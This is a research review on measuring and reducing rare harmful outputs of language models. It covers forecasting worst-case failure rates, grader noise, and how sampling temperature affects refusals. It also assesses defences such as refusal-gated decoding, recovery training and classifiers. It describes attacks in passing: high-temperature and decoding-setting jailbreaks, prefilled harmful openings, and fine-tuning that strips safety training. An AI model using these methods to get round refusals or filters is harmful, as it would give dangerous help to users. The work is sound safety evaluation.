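Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict how dangerous. They call a query's one-shot failure rate its elicitation probability, and they forecast three quantities for a deployment with *n* queries:

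- the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among the *n* queries;
- the behaviour frequency, which is the share of queries with an elicitation probability above some threshold;
- the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one failure if each query gets one answer.

The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as the highest flood in a century. For each query, Jones and colleagues compute a score from its elicitation probability *p*:

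$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

If the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, one of the standard distributions for maxima, the top score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. One forecasting method fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to larger numbers of queries.

For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000. The natural logarithms are −13.8 and −9.2, so ten times as many queries shrinks the logarithm's magnitude by a third. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the probability is 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. A test that sampled one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly not have elicited the behavior.

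To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They forecast from 100 to 1,000 queries to between 10,000 and 90,000, or up to 500,000 for aggregate risk. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten:

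| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.76–0.84 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The method clearly beats the baseline, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Its forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the rest must have been off by a factor of more than a thousand on average. These misses are less serious than they sound because many of the probabilities were tiny. The method underestimated the worst-query risk, which is more dangerous than overestimating it, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

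Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would output one fixed sentence, such as a particular recipe for chlorine gas, because computing it takes only one pass through the model. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and checked them for a key ingredient or step. The forecasts of worst-query risk in that test were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5, though they extended only to 10,000 queries. Forecasts also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where the system prompt varied instead of the query.

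The forecasts can also help divide a red-teaming budget. Jones and colleagues used them to decide whether to generate many queries with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. Choosing by forecast gave the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

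All of this assumes that future queries resemble the test queries, but attackers who adapt to the model will violate that assumption. The fit also depends on only ten data points, and the largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, while a popular service handles billions of queries. Forecasters should also measure elicitation probabilities at the deployed settings from the start, because the results depend on temperature. Jones and colleagues generated their queries at *T* = 1, and their aggregate forecasts assume one answer per query at *T* = 1. In a two-way choice, a forecast of 1.7% at *T* = 1 would become 0.3% for a service running at *T* = 0.7.

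Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentences with their own estimates of how likely any harmful answer was. Using 30% of their reworded requests, they could predict the worst-case risk on the other 70% reasonably well. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) extends the idea by training agents so that a small set of tasks is enough to forecast their worst case.

### Rare failures under greedy decoding

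The prompts a model receives still vary by chance when greedy decoding (*T* = 0) makes its answer to each one deterministic. Such a model may fail on one prompt in a billion, and that rate is as hard to measure by sampling as any other rate that low.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared methods for estimating how often a small model's top next token would be a particular word, given random prompts with each token drawn independently. They chose words with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they had measured with about 4 billion samples. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for plain sampling to find most of these words even once.

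They compared two approaches. The first, importance sampling, searches for prompts that trigger the word and reweights them by how likely they were to occur. The second, activation extrapolation, works without finding a triggering prompt. Its best version splits each of the model's internal activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different prompts, turning 65,536 real activations into about 4 billion artificial ones. It then counts how many of these would produce the word.

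Importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because a search can miss real failures that are very hard to trigger. They tested models with at most four layers, and the behaviour was a single token, so the results provide little evidence about harmful answers from a large model.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) addresses a weakness in that comparison. When a search finds no triggering prompt, its estimate is zero, and the error measure that Wu and Hilton used is undefined at zero. Wu and Hilton avoided this problem by adjusting each method's estimates to fit the true probabilities, which a real tester wouldn't know. Parulekar and Liu propose a measure that stays finite at zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate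 is than an overestimate.

They also propose a new estimator, which breaks one very rare event into a chain of more common ones. A one-in-a-million event could be split into six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. When the scoring penalized underestimates and overestimates about equally, the new estimator beat Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method on two of three small models and nearly tied on the third. When it penalized underestimates much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. That bias may be useful when a failure would be catastrophic.

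Both of these methods use the model's internals. For commercial services that don't reveal them, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) introduces RARETRAP, which estimates how often a severe behaviour would occur under a stated distribution of prompts and describes the prompts that cause it. Ordinary attack searches can find such prompts but don't estimate their probability. The usefulness of the estimate depends on the chosen distribution, so a tester would still have to show that the distribution resembles what users send.

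## Grading the samples and reporting the settings

The estimates in the previous section assume that someone can tell a failure from an acceptable answer. When there are 20,000 answers, a grader model usually does this, and its verdicts vary with its own sampling temperature. Its mistakes can also depend on the temperature at which the answers were sampled.

### The grader's own temperature

Suppose the grader's logit for "harmful" is 6 higher than its logit for "acceptable" on a plainly harmful answer. At *T* = 1, the grader gives the wrong verdict about once in 400 readings. On a borderline answer, where the difference is 0.5, it gives the less likely verdict 38% of the time at *T* = 1, 27% at *T* = 0.5 and 0.7% at *T* = 0.1.

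Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found this problem in aisev, the safety-testing software of Japan's AI Safety Institute, which has been open source since September 2025 (Japan AISI, 2026). aisev called its grader without setting a temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. Answers near the boundary passed in one run and failed in the next, and over 20 identical runs the disagreement on a single item reached about 50%. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the flips, but one or two of seven borderline items still flipped when a top-k of 1 forced greedy decoding, presumably because of the rounding errors described earlier. Because the seven items were chosen for being borderline, we can't estimate from them how common such flips are in a full test.

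Some graders can't run at a low temperature. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) describes grading the homework of 23 students five times with each of four OpenAI models. With gpt-4.1, which allows a temperature of 0, none of the grader's confidence labels changed between runs. With gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini, which needed a temperature of at least 1, 7.9% and 9.7% of the labels changed. These are different models, so temperature may not explain the whole gap. But earlier work summarised in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) also found graders less consistent at a higher temperature. They repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at *T* = 0 and as little as 70% at *T* = 1.

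The most thorough experiment comes from Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had graders judge the same material ten times at each of six temperatures. These are the results for Qwen3-Next-80B when it picked the better of two chatbot answers, either directly or after writing out its reasoning:

| | *T* = 0.01 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
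| Direct: agrees with people | 61% | 62% | 59% |
| Direct: same verdict in consecutive runs | 98% | 96% | 84% |
| Reasoning first: agrees with people | 59% | 59% | 53% |
| Reasoning first: same verdict in consecutive runs | 94% | 90% | 66% |
| Reasoning first: unreadable verdicts | 4% | 6% | 37% |

Between 0.01 and 1, raising the temperature made the grader less consistent but no less accurate. Reasoning before giving a verdict made it less consistent at every temperature, probably because a different chain of reasoning can end in a different verdict. (The agreement figures seem to leave out unreadable verdicts. If they included them, the grader would have matched people on 84% of its readable verdicts at *T* = 3, up from about 61%.) Li and colleagues kept top-p at 0.95, which removes very unlikely verdicts, so a grader without that cut-off might vary more.

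Other measurements also show steady averages. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a grader scored 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The typical spread of the five scores rose from 0.07 at *T* = 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1, but the average scores ranked the answers equally well at all three temperatures, with a correlation of about 0.88. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that two overall measures of how often graders contradict themselves barely changed between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.9.

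A noisy grader may do little harm to an average over thousands of answers, but it does more when one verdict decides something, such as whether a model passes a release test. It also distorts at-least-once rates, because a single mistaken "harmful" among hundreds of verdicts counts as a successful attack.

A low temperature is therefore the better default for a grader, even when the target should run at *T* = 1, because users experience the target's randomness but the grader's only adds measurement noise. If the provider fixes the grader's temperature at 1, the tester can grade each answer several times and take the majority verdict. For an answer that the grader labels harmful 70% of the time, a single verdict differs from the most common one 30% of the time, a majority of five differs 16% of the time, and a majority of fifteen differs 5% of the time. If the most common verdict is wrong,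 more votes make a wrong result more likely.

When the grader's token probabilities are available, the tester can skip sampling its verdicts and flag every answer whose probability of being harmful is above a threshold. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) tune their graders' thresholds in *AILuminate*, a safety benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons, so that fewer unsafe answers get through.

### How grader error can imitate a temperature effect

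Sampling the target at a high temperature produces broken text, which can cause a grader to flag harmless answers or miss harmful ones. A grader that searches for stock refusal phrases will count a garbled refusal as compliance. A language model grader may flag an answer that opens with "Sure, first you" and then turns into nonsense. Chouldechova and colleagues note that the grader in the 2023 decoding experiment flagged answers that contained only a marker for an unknown word or for the end of the text, until the researchers filtered them out. A grader may also dismiss an answer as gibberish when a patient reader could still extract the dangerous steps.

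Let α be the true failure rate, TPR (the true positive rate) the share of failures that the grader catches, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags. The rate that the tester observes is, on average,

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{TPR}\times\alpha + \text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$$

Here are three invented cases:

| | True rate | Failures caught | Acceptable answers flagged | Observed rate |
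|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T* = 0.7 | 2% | 90% | 1% | 2.8% |
| *T* = 1.5, grader flags broken text | 2% | 90% | 8% | 9.6% |
| *T* = 1.5, grader dismisses broken text | 4% | 40% | 1% | 2.6% |

In the second row, the observed rate more than triples although the model fails no more often. In the third, the true rate doubles but the observed rate falls slightly. A tester who ran only one of these graders would confidently draw the wrong conclusion about temperature.

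A grader that is equally accurate at both temperatures can still produce a false difference in failure rates. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the grader is 80% accurate on each. The grader errs more often towards "harmful" on one system and towards "acceptable" on the other, so the observed failure rates are 60% and 46%.

The problem is worst for rare failures. In the refuse-or-comply example at *T* = 1, the model complies once in 400 answers. A grader that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of refusals would give a rate of 1.2%, nearly five times too high, and about four in five of its flags would be false alarms. If its errors are independent, it would flag at least one of 100 safe answers 63% of the time. An at-least-once rate measured this way can therefore reflect the grader's errors more than the target's behavior.

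### Checks on the grader

The tester saves a few hundred answers and has the grader judge each one five times at the settings used in the study. Because the answers don't change, any change in the verdict comes from the grader. Without this check, a model that gives the same borderline answer every time can look as if it refuses only sometimes. The grader has to produce a new verdict each time rather than reuse a stored one.

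*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) uses two measures for such repeats, percent agreement and Fleiss' kappa. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This correction matters in safety work, where most answers are acceptable. If two graders each flag 5% of answers at random, they still agree 90.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0. When Larsen brought in a second grader, the two graders agreed on 91.7% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.74.

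**Have people label answers at every temperature.** Two graders can share the same mistakes, so some human labels are necessary, and labels from *T* = 0.7 won't reveal how the grader handles text sampled at 1.5. With estimates of TPR and FPR at each temperature, the tester can turn the formula round:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

In the second row of the table, this gives (9.6 − 8)/(90 − 8), or 2%, which matches the true failure rate. But an FPR of 8% estimated from 200 labelled answers is typically off by about 1.9 percentage points, almost as much as the failure rate. When failures are rare, it is better for people to read every flagged answer. In 1,000 answers, the grader would flag about 96, of which 18 would be real failures, and it would miss two more.

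Those missed failures can add up. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes a human check on LlamaGuard, the grader for MLCommons' first safety benchmark. LlamaGuard flagged 4.8% of 560,170 answers as unsafe. Three annotators then labelled 1,320 answers, half of them flagged, and judged 54% of the flagged answers and 13% of the unflagged ones unsafe.

If those shares hold for the full set, about 15% of the answers were unsafe, three times the reported figure. This estimate is rough because the sample was chosen to cover every model and hazard and wasn't random. MLCommons put the grader's overall accuracy at about 85% and judged it sufficient for that version, although a grader that called every answer safe would have scored about the same.

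**Testers should count incoherent answers separately.** The grader should judge whether a reader can follow an answer before judging whether it is harmful. An answer that has some garbled words but still gives usable instructions counts as a failure. The tester can then report failures as a share of all answers and as a share of readable ones. These two shares can move in opposite directions as the temperature rises. The grader's unreadable verdicts also need their own count. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) recovers a verdict from malformed output where possible, and excludes and logs the cases that still fail after a limited number of retries. It also uses graders from three companies and runs them at *T* = 0 instead of the original benchmark's 0.5.

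### What benchmarks report

MLCommons has changed its policy on temperature. It sampled all 13 models in the 2024 benchmark at *T* = 0.01, with a top-p of 0.7. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* states that models may give more unsafe answers at higher temperatures, and that MLCommons will test at several temperatures in future.

For AILuminate, its successor, Ghosh and colleagues instead require the tested system to run at the temperature and options that users get by default, or at those the vendor clearly recommends for the purpose. MLCommons' draft jailbreak benchmark builds on AILuminate and keeps the same grading logic. According to MLCommons, it measures each system first under the standard conditions of a naive user, then under attack.

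This is the right rule for someone choosing a product, though it means two systems may be compared at different temperatures. A researcher who wants to know which model's training worked better would also need to compare them at the same temperature.

Ghosh and colleagues name temperature as one source of variation in their scores but consider grader error the largest source of error. They designed the grader to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, so it flags many safe ones. Most AILuminate grades compare a system with a reference system scored by the same grader, which cancels much of this bias. It cancels less if one system's answers are harder to grade, for instance because the vendor's default temperature is higher. The top grade doesn't use a reference system. It requires at most 0.1% unsafe answers, so a perfectly safe system couldn't earn it if the grader wrongly flagged even 1%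 of acceptable answers.

Smaller benchmarks vary in how fully they report their settings. Xie and colleagues give the temperature, top-p and length limit for SORRY-Bench, and say which models ran at a fixed temperature of 1.0 because the API allowed no other value. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) left each model at its provider's default temperature without recording the values, and lists this as a limitation. It used Claude Opus 4.6 at *T* = 0 to grade 16 of the models, and Opus 4.8, which doesn't accept that setting, to grade the other four. Regrading 100 answers with independent graders gave 89% to 94% agreement, so the switch probably had little effect on the results, but a reader comparing two of the models would still want to know about it.

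Settings other than temperature also go unreported. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran one attack on Llama-3.1-8B under several set-ups that a careful researcher might choose. The attack's success rate was 47% without a system prompt and between 71% and 85% with one, depending on numerical precision, token filtering and the template that wraps each message. A system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model, needs these details as much as an academic paper does. Without them, an outsider who measures a different refusal rate can't tell whether the model has changed or only the test.

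### Greedy scores or distributions

Beyer and colleagues list common faults of safety evaluation, including relying on greedy decoding, mixing one-shot and many-attempt success rates, and failing to check verdicts by hand. They also point out that a typical test leaves a lot of uncertainty. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 42% to 58%, even if the model always gives the same answer to a given prompt. Greedy decoding makes that result easier to repeat but doesn't narrow the interval, because the uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts.

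Greedy scores can also overstate a model's ability or safety. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, found that greedy decoding generally beat sampling on the benchmarks they tested, so a greedy score will tend to overstate how well a model performs for users at a higher default temperature. They also found that alignment training can make sampled results less variable. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) began with a conventional safety test that took three answers per prompt at *T* = 0. Every model scored well, and several showed no failures on a large majority of prompts, but three nearly identical answers were very unlikely to reveal a failure that occurs once in 400.

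Greedy decoding is usually defended as reproducible, but *Stochastic CHAOS* distinguishes two kinds of reproducibility. Bitwise determinism means that the same prompt always returns exactly the same text. Distributional reproducibility means that repeated tests find the same outcomes at the same frequencies. A test at *T* = 1 can be distributionally reproducible even if the individual outputs differ between runs. *Stochastic CHAOS* argues that evaluations should aim for distributional reproducibility, but grants that identical outputs are very useful for debugging and for checking whether an update broke something.

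There is still a good case for low temperature. One greedy answer to each of 440 prompts gives the tester 440 answers to grade, while 100 samples of each give 44,000. Sampling each prompt once also takes only 440 answers, but the result is noisy. If every prompt has a 10% failure rate, the measured overall rate will typically differ from the true rate by about 1.4 percentage points, enough to hide or imitate a small improvement between two versions of a model. Greedy decoding removes nearly all of that noise. It also lets a researcher compare models without depending on vendors' differing defaults, and any failure it finds is serious, because the model produced it by using the most likely token at every step.

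Where the provider allows it, it makes sense to report both the greedy score, for quick comparisons, and a distribution at the deployed settings, to show what users face. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of ability with a grader at *T* = 0, has a useful format: it reports the chance that one answer is correct, that at least one of four is correct, and that all four are. Replacing "correct" with "harmful" turns the first two into the one-shot and at-least-once failure rates.

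It also uses a better estimate of the at-least-once rate than putting a measured failure rate into 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. If a prompt produced *c* failures in *n* answers, the estimate for *K* answers is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{K}\Big/\binom{n}{K}$$

For each prompt, the tester calculates the share of all possible sets of *K* answers, drawn from the *n* collected, that contain at least one failure. The tester then averages these shares across prompts.

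### A specimen record

Every name and number in this record is invented, but the rates follow from the counts.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target model | Example-70B, weights of 14 September 2026, 8-bit, with the serving program's version and configuration on file |
| Deployed settings | *T* = 1.0, top-p 1.0, no top-k or min-p, reasoning off; checked on 2 and 9 November 2026 |
| Target settings in the test | Same as deployed, with the same system prompt and length limit |
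| Attacker | Example-Attack-8B, *T* = 1.0, top-p 1.0; one rewording of each request |
| Grader | Example-Judge-30B, *T* = 0, one verdict per answer; people judged the 12 answers with unreadable verdicts |
| Samples | 200 harmful requests, 100 answers to each |
| Flagged answers | 240, of which people confirmed 90 as failures |
| Missed failures | None in 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged answers that people read |
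| Repeat grading | 500 answers, five verdicts each; the verdict changed on 11 |
| Incoherent answers | 60 of 20,000 (0.3%) |
| Failures per request | None on 176 requests, 1 on 15, 5 on 6, 15 on 3 |
| One-shot failure rate | 0.45% (95% interval 0.17% to 0.73%) |
| At-least-once failure rate | 3.2% in 10 answers; 12% in 100 answers (95% interval 8% to 17%) |
| Greedy failures | None in 200 answers, one per request |
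| Separate search | First token at *T* = 1.5, five answers per request; failures on 17 requests, 9 of them new; no rate claimed |

The row of failures per request lets a reader recalculate the rest. A reader with only the one-shot rate of 0.45% who put it into 1 − (1 − *p*)^100 would get an at-least-once rate of 36%, three times the real figure, because half of the failures came from three requests. Because of the same clustering, treating the 20,000 answers as independent would give an interval for the one-shot rate of 0.36% to 0.54%, which is far too narrow for a test of 200 requests.

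The entry on missed failures is the weakest. By the 3/*n* rule, finding no failures in a sample of 1,000 unflagged answers means that up to 0.3% of all unflagged answers could still be failures. That would be up to two-thirds as many failures as people confirmed.

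## Reducing a model's dependence on temperature

When tests show that a model refuses a request at one temperature and sometimes complies at another, the developer can change either the model's weights or the software that runs the model. The simplest software change is to lower the temperature, but that makes the text less varied and, as explained earlier, makes some failures more common.

### Refusal-gated decoding

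Howard and colleagues designed refusal-gated decoding for people who want varied text at high temperatures but the same refusals as under greedy decoding. For each prompt, the software works like this:

1. It generates up to three tokens greedily.
2. After each token, it compares the text so far with a list of known refusal openings. "I" passes, because it could still become "I cannot". "Sure" fails.
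3. If the text fails, the software throws the greedy tokens away and samples an ordinary answer to the original prompt at the chosen temperature.
4. If all three tokens pass, greedy decoding continues. The software returns the greedy answer if it still matches a known opening at the end, and otherwise goes back to step 3.

The list combines stock phrases with openings learned from each model's refusals. Because the software discards the greedy tokens, the gate does not change the distribution of the sampled answers.

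Howard and colleagues tested seven open-weight models, with reasoning off, on 2,650 harmful and harmless prompts. They drew ten answers per prompt at each of three temperatures, using cut-off rules that kept the text mostly readable. At *T* = 2, direct sampling kept 91.9% of the refusals that the models gave under greedy decoding, and the gate kept 98.3%. The difference is larger over repeated attempts. This table gives the share of greedily refused prompts for which at least one of the ten answers was a coherent non-refusal, as a range across the seven models:

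| Temperature | Direct sampling | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2–17.2% | 1.3–9.6% |
| 1.5 | 5.9–25.8% | 1.4–11.2% |
| 2 | 14.5–38.2% | 1.5–11.9% |

The gate added 2.2% to 4.3% to the median delay on prompts that the model didn't refuse, because it usually needed only one to three extra tokens. Generating a complete greedy answer first would have nearly doubled the delay. A second version uses the model's activations to predict whether it will refuse, and skips the greedy tokens when the prediction is confident. That version added at most 0.5%, although the timings for six of the models left out the small amount of computation for the prediction.

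In the refuse-or-comply example, greedy decoding always refuses, so a gate that caught every refusal would cut the failure rate to zero at every temperature. Real gates miss refusals with unusual openings. With Qwen2.5-7B, the gate missed 20% of the greedy refusals, mostly because they opened with deflection or pushback instead of a stock phrase. The prompts for those refusals went to ordinary sampling, and about a fifth of them got a non-refusal.

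The gate's main limit is that it preserves the greedy decision even when that decision is wrong. Qwen2.5-7B refused 75.6% of the largest set of harmful requests both under greedy decoding and with the gate at *T* = 2. The gate also preserves mistaken refusals. Gemma-4-E4B answered 76.6% of one set of harmless requests when sampled directly at *T* = 2 but only 68.5% with the gate, because direct sampling turned some of its mistaken refusals into answers.

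The gate also has no effect on prompts whose greedy answer is harmless but not a refusal. At *T* = 2, between 0.7% and 1.4% of the sampled answers to such prompts were harmful. Howard and colleagues call this a low risk, but the rate is three to six times the one-in-400 rate of the running example. Grader error may account for some of the harmful ratings.

Reasoning models are a harder case. The answer begins after the reasoning, so the software might have to generate all the reasoning greedily before it could check for a refusal.

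### Why refusals depend on the first few tokens

A three-token check works because a refusal is usually recognizable from its first words. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) traced this to safety training. The researchers took versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with no safety training and made each answer begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". On 330 harmful requests, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The models could already continue a refusal without safety training, so safety training could succeed just by making the opening words more likely.

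Safety-trained models seem to have learned this shortcut. Qi and colleagues compared the probabilities that these models and their versions without safety training gave to each token of harmful answers. The probabilities were very different for the first few tokens and similar after that. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama 2 7B went on to give a harmful answer 42.1% of the time.

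Reinforcement learning doesn't correct this, because rollouts that open with a refusal contain no half-finished harmful answers to penalise.

Training on written examples of refusals has a similar weakness. The push on a token's logit is proportional to one minus its current probability, so a first word with a 10% probability gets a push of 0.9, while a later word with a 99% probability gets 0.01. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that if the later tokens are nearly certain, training mainly changes the early ones. In their measurements, however, the later tokens had average probabilities of only around 0.5, so the effect is weaker in real models than the theorem implies.

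This explains why refusals would be sensitive to sampling. Temperature affects how often the model begins a response with something other than a refusal, and after such an opening a shallowly trained model is unlikely to return to refusing.

### Training on more settings, or on recovery

In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues proposed a decoding attack and a training method to counter it. They sampled answers under many decoding settings and aligned the model on those answers. Other researchers later disputed the main comparison reported for the attack.

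Using many settings makes the training less dependent on any one of them, but it is an inefficient way to find rare failures. Suppose a developer draws one answer at each of 20 temperatures, evenly spaced from 0.05 to 1. In the refuse-or-comply example, the chance that at least one answer complies is 0.8%. Drawing all 20 answers at *T* = 1 would raise that chance to 4.8%. The lower temperatures add little, because they make a failure more common only if it is already the likelier answer at *T* = 1.

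Qi and colleagues instead trained Llama 2 7B Chat to refuse harmful requests even after it had begun to answer them. They collected 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. In half of the training examples, the model learned to refuse from the beginning. In the other half, the response began with between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer, and the model learned to break off and refuse. They also mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful.

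They then repeated the decoding attack, sampling at 20 temperatures up to 1, 20 values of top-p and nine of top-k, and counting only the worst answer to each request:

| Test | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|
| Worst answer across decoding settings, 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Worst answer across decoding settings, the 2023 attack's 100 requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
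| First 40 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The cost in usefulness was small. Against a fixed older model, the win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

These are large improvements, but the test stopped at *T* = 1, and the worst answer across all settings doesn't show how the failure rate varies with temperature. The comparison also lacks a model that received the same amount of ordinary refusal training. Lyu and colleagues later included one in a test with 25 supplied tokens, where it gave harmful answers 75.3% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the model trained on recovery. Recovery examples therefore help against supplied openings. They probably also explain most of the gain under sampling, but Lyu and colleagues didn't vary the decoding settings in that test.

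Deeper training can lower the failure rate at every temperature and still leave the model more sensitive to temperature in relative terms. Suppose that after a compliant opening the model has three more chances to turn back, and that refusal leads by 2 logits each time. Ignoring nonsense tokens, the chance of a complete harmful answer is:

| Temperature | Only the opening protects | Three later chances to refuse |
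|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 239,000 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 56 | 1 in 6,100 |
| 2 | 1 in 21 | 1 in 1,100 |

Between *T* = 1 and *T* = 1.5, the failure rate rises sevenfold in the first model and 39-fold in the second. The second model is much safer at both temperatures, but testing it at *T* = 1 is less predictive of how it behaves at 1.5.

Papers on newer training methods also report effects later in the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged version of DPO that suppresses unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO at positions 20 to 100. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety and finds that the effect on harmful requests persists through the reasoning and the final answer. Both results are encouraging, but a change in token probabilities doesn't measure how often a model fails, so a developer would still have to sample the trained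 model at several temperatures to find out.

In *ShallowDefend*, described earlier, the model still makes the safety decision early, but it does so in the assessment and label it writes first instead of in the opening words of a refusal.

### Stopping an answer partway through

Some methods try to get the same depth without retraining the model. During decoding, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) penalises certain tokens that the untrained model favours more than the safety-trained one does. This cut the success rate of supplied harmful openings from 47.5% to 0.2%. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into a half-written answer. The model's internal state at that marker distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones much more clearly than its state at the answer's last word does. *Speculative Safety-Aware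 Decoding* (2025) combines the model's token probabilities with those of a small safety-trained expert model.

Methods that act throughout an answer could catch a harmful sample that was missed at the opening, which the refusal gate can't do, but they need careful testing on harmless requests. Howard and colleagues tested SafeDecoding, an older method that uses an expert model to steer the first two tokens, on Llama-3.1-8B at *T* = 2. It refused 99.7% of one set of harmful requests, compared with 92.3% for the gate, but answered only 33.9% of the matching harmless requests, compared with 86.4% for the gate.

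### Fixed settings and separate classifiers

A provider can also stop users from changing the temperature, as Google and Anthropic now do on their newest models. This requires no extra computation, but any failure at the fixed setting remains.

A separate classifier can check the prompt, the answer or both. If it reads only the prompt, the target's temperature can't affect its result. A classifier that reads answers has more failures to catch as the temperature rises. If it catches 95% of them, the rate of harmful answers that get through in the refuse-or-comply example falls to one in 8,000 at *T* = 1 and one in 1,100 at *T* = 1.5, which is still a sevenfold difference. An attacker who made 1,000 attempts at *T* = 1.5 would have a 59% chance of getting at least one harmful answer past the classifier, if its misses were independent.

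*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that such a system of classifiers for Claude added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer requests and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a design that needs less computing, in which a simple probe of the model's activations screens every exchange and a larger group of classifiers acts as a second stage. This design was the most robust and efficient of the four systems compared.

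Classifiers can also set the temperature instead of blocking requests. Howard and colleagues used two small classifiers, Shieldstral and TPC, to send suspicious prompts to greedy decoding. These preserved about as many refusals as the gate and added less delay in most cases. But on one benchmark, they also triggered greedy decoding for 40% to 77% of the prompts that the models would have answered. Users would still get answers to those prompts, but repeating a prompt would always give the same answer.

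### Costs, and what open-weight users can undo

The reported costs come from different models and tests, so they give only a rough comparison:

| Remedy | Reported cost | How someone with the weights can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings | Users can't adjust variety | Choose other settings |
| Refusal-gated decoding | 2–4% more delay; preserves mistaken refusals | Leave out the gate |
| SafeDecoding | 4% more delay; many more refusals of harmless requests | Leave out the expert model |
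| *Constitutional Classifiers* | 23.7% more computing; 0.38 points more refusals | Leave out the classifiers |
| Training on recovery examples | Win rate down 2.3 points, plus the cost of training | Retrain the model |

Only the last remedy stays in place when a user controls the software, and retraining can weaken it. After Qi and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 100 harmful examples, the original model gave harmful answers to 88.9% of requests and the more deeply trained one to 55.2%. When they limited how far fine-tuning could change the first few tokens, the original model's rate was 4.6%. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could impose that limit, but someone with the weights could ignore it.

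The software remedies are still useful for open-weight models, because many people who run these models aren't trying to get harmful answers. A company that hosts such a model can also use a gate or a classifier that its customers can't switch off. The developer should therefore publish any gate and recommended settings with the weights, but should also put as much protection as possible into the weights themselves, because some hosts may not use the gate or the settings.

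### Testing again after a remedy

The first retest should use the same requests, settings, grader and number of answers as the original test. A developer who counted the worst of 392 answers before the remedy and one answer afterwards would see an improvement even if nothing had changed. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that mismatches like this are often impossible to correct later without very detailed records, which is a good reason to save every answer.

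The developer should next test the model outside the conditions the remedy was designed for, at temperatures above the highest used in training and with looser cut-offs. In the example with three later chances to refuse, 10,000 answers at *T* = 1 would probably contain no failures, while 10,000 at *T* = 2 would contain about nine. The developer should also test greedy decoding, in case training has made a harmful answer the most likely one for some prompt.

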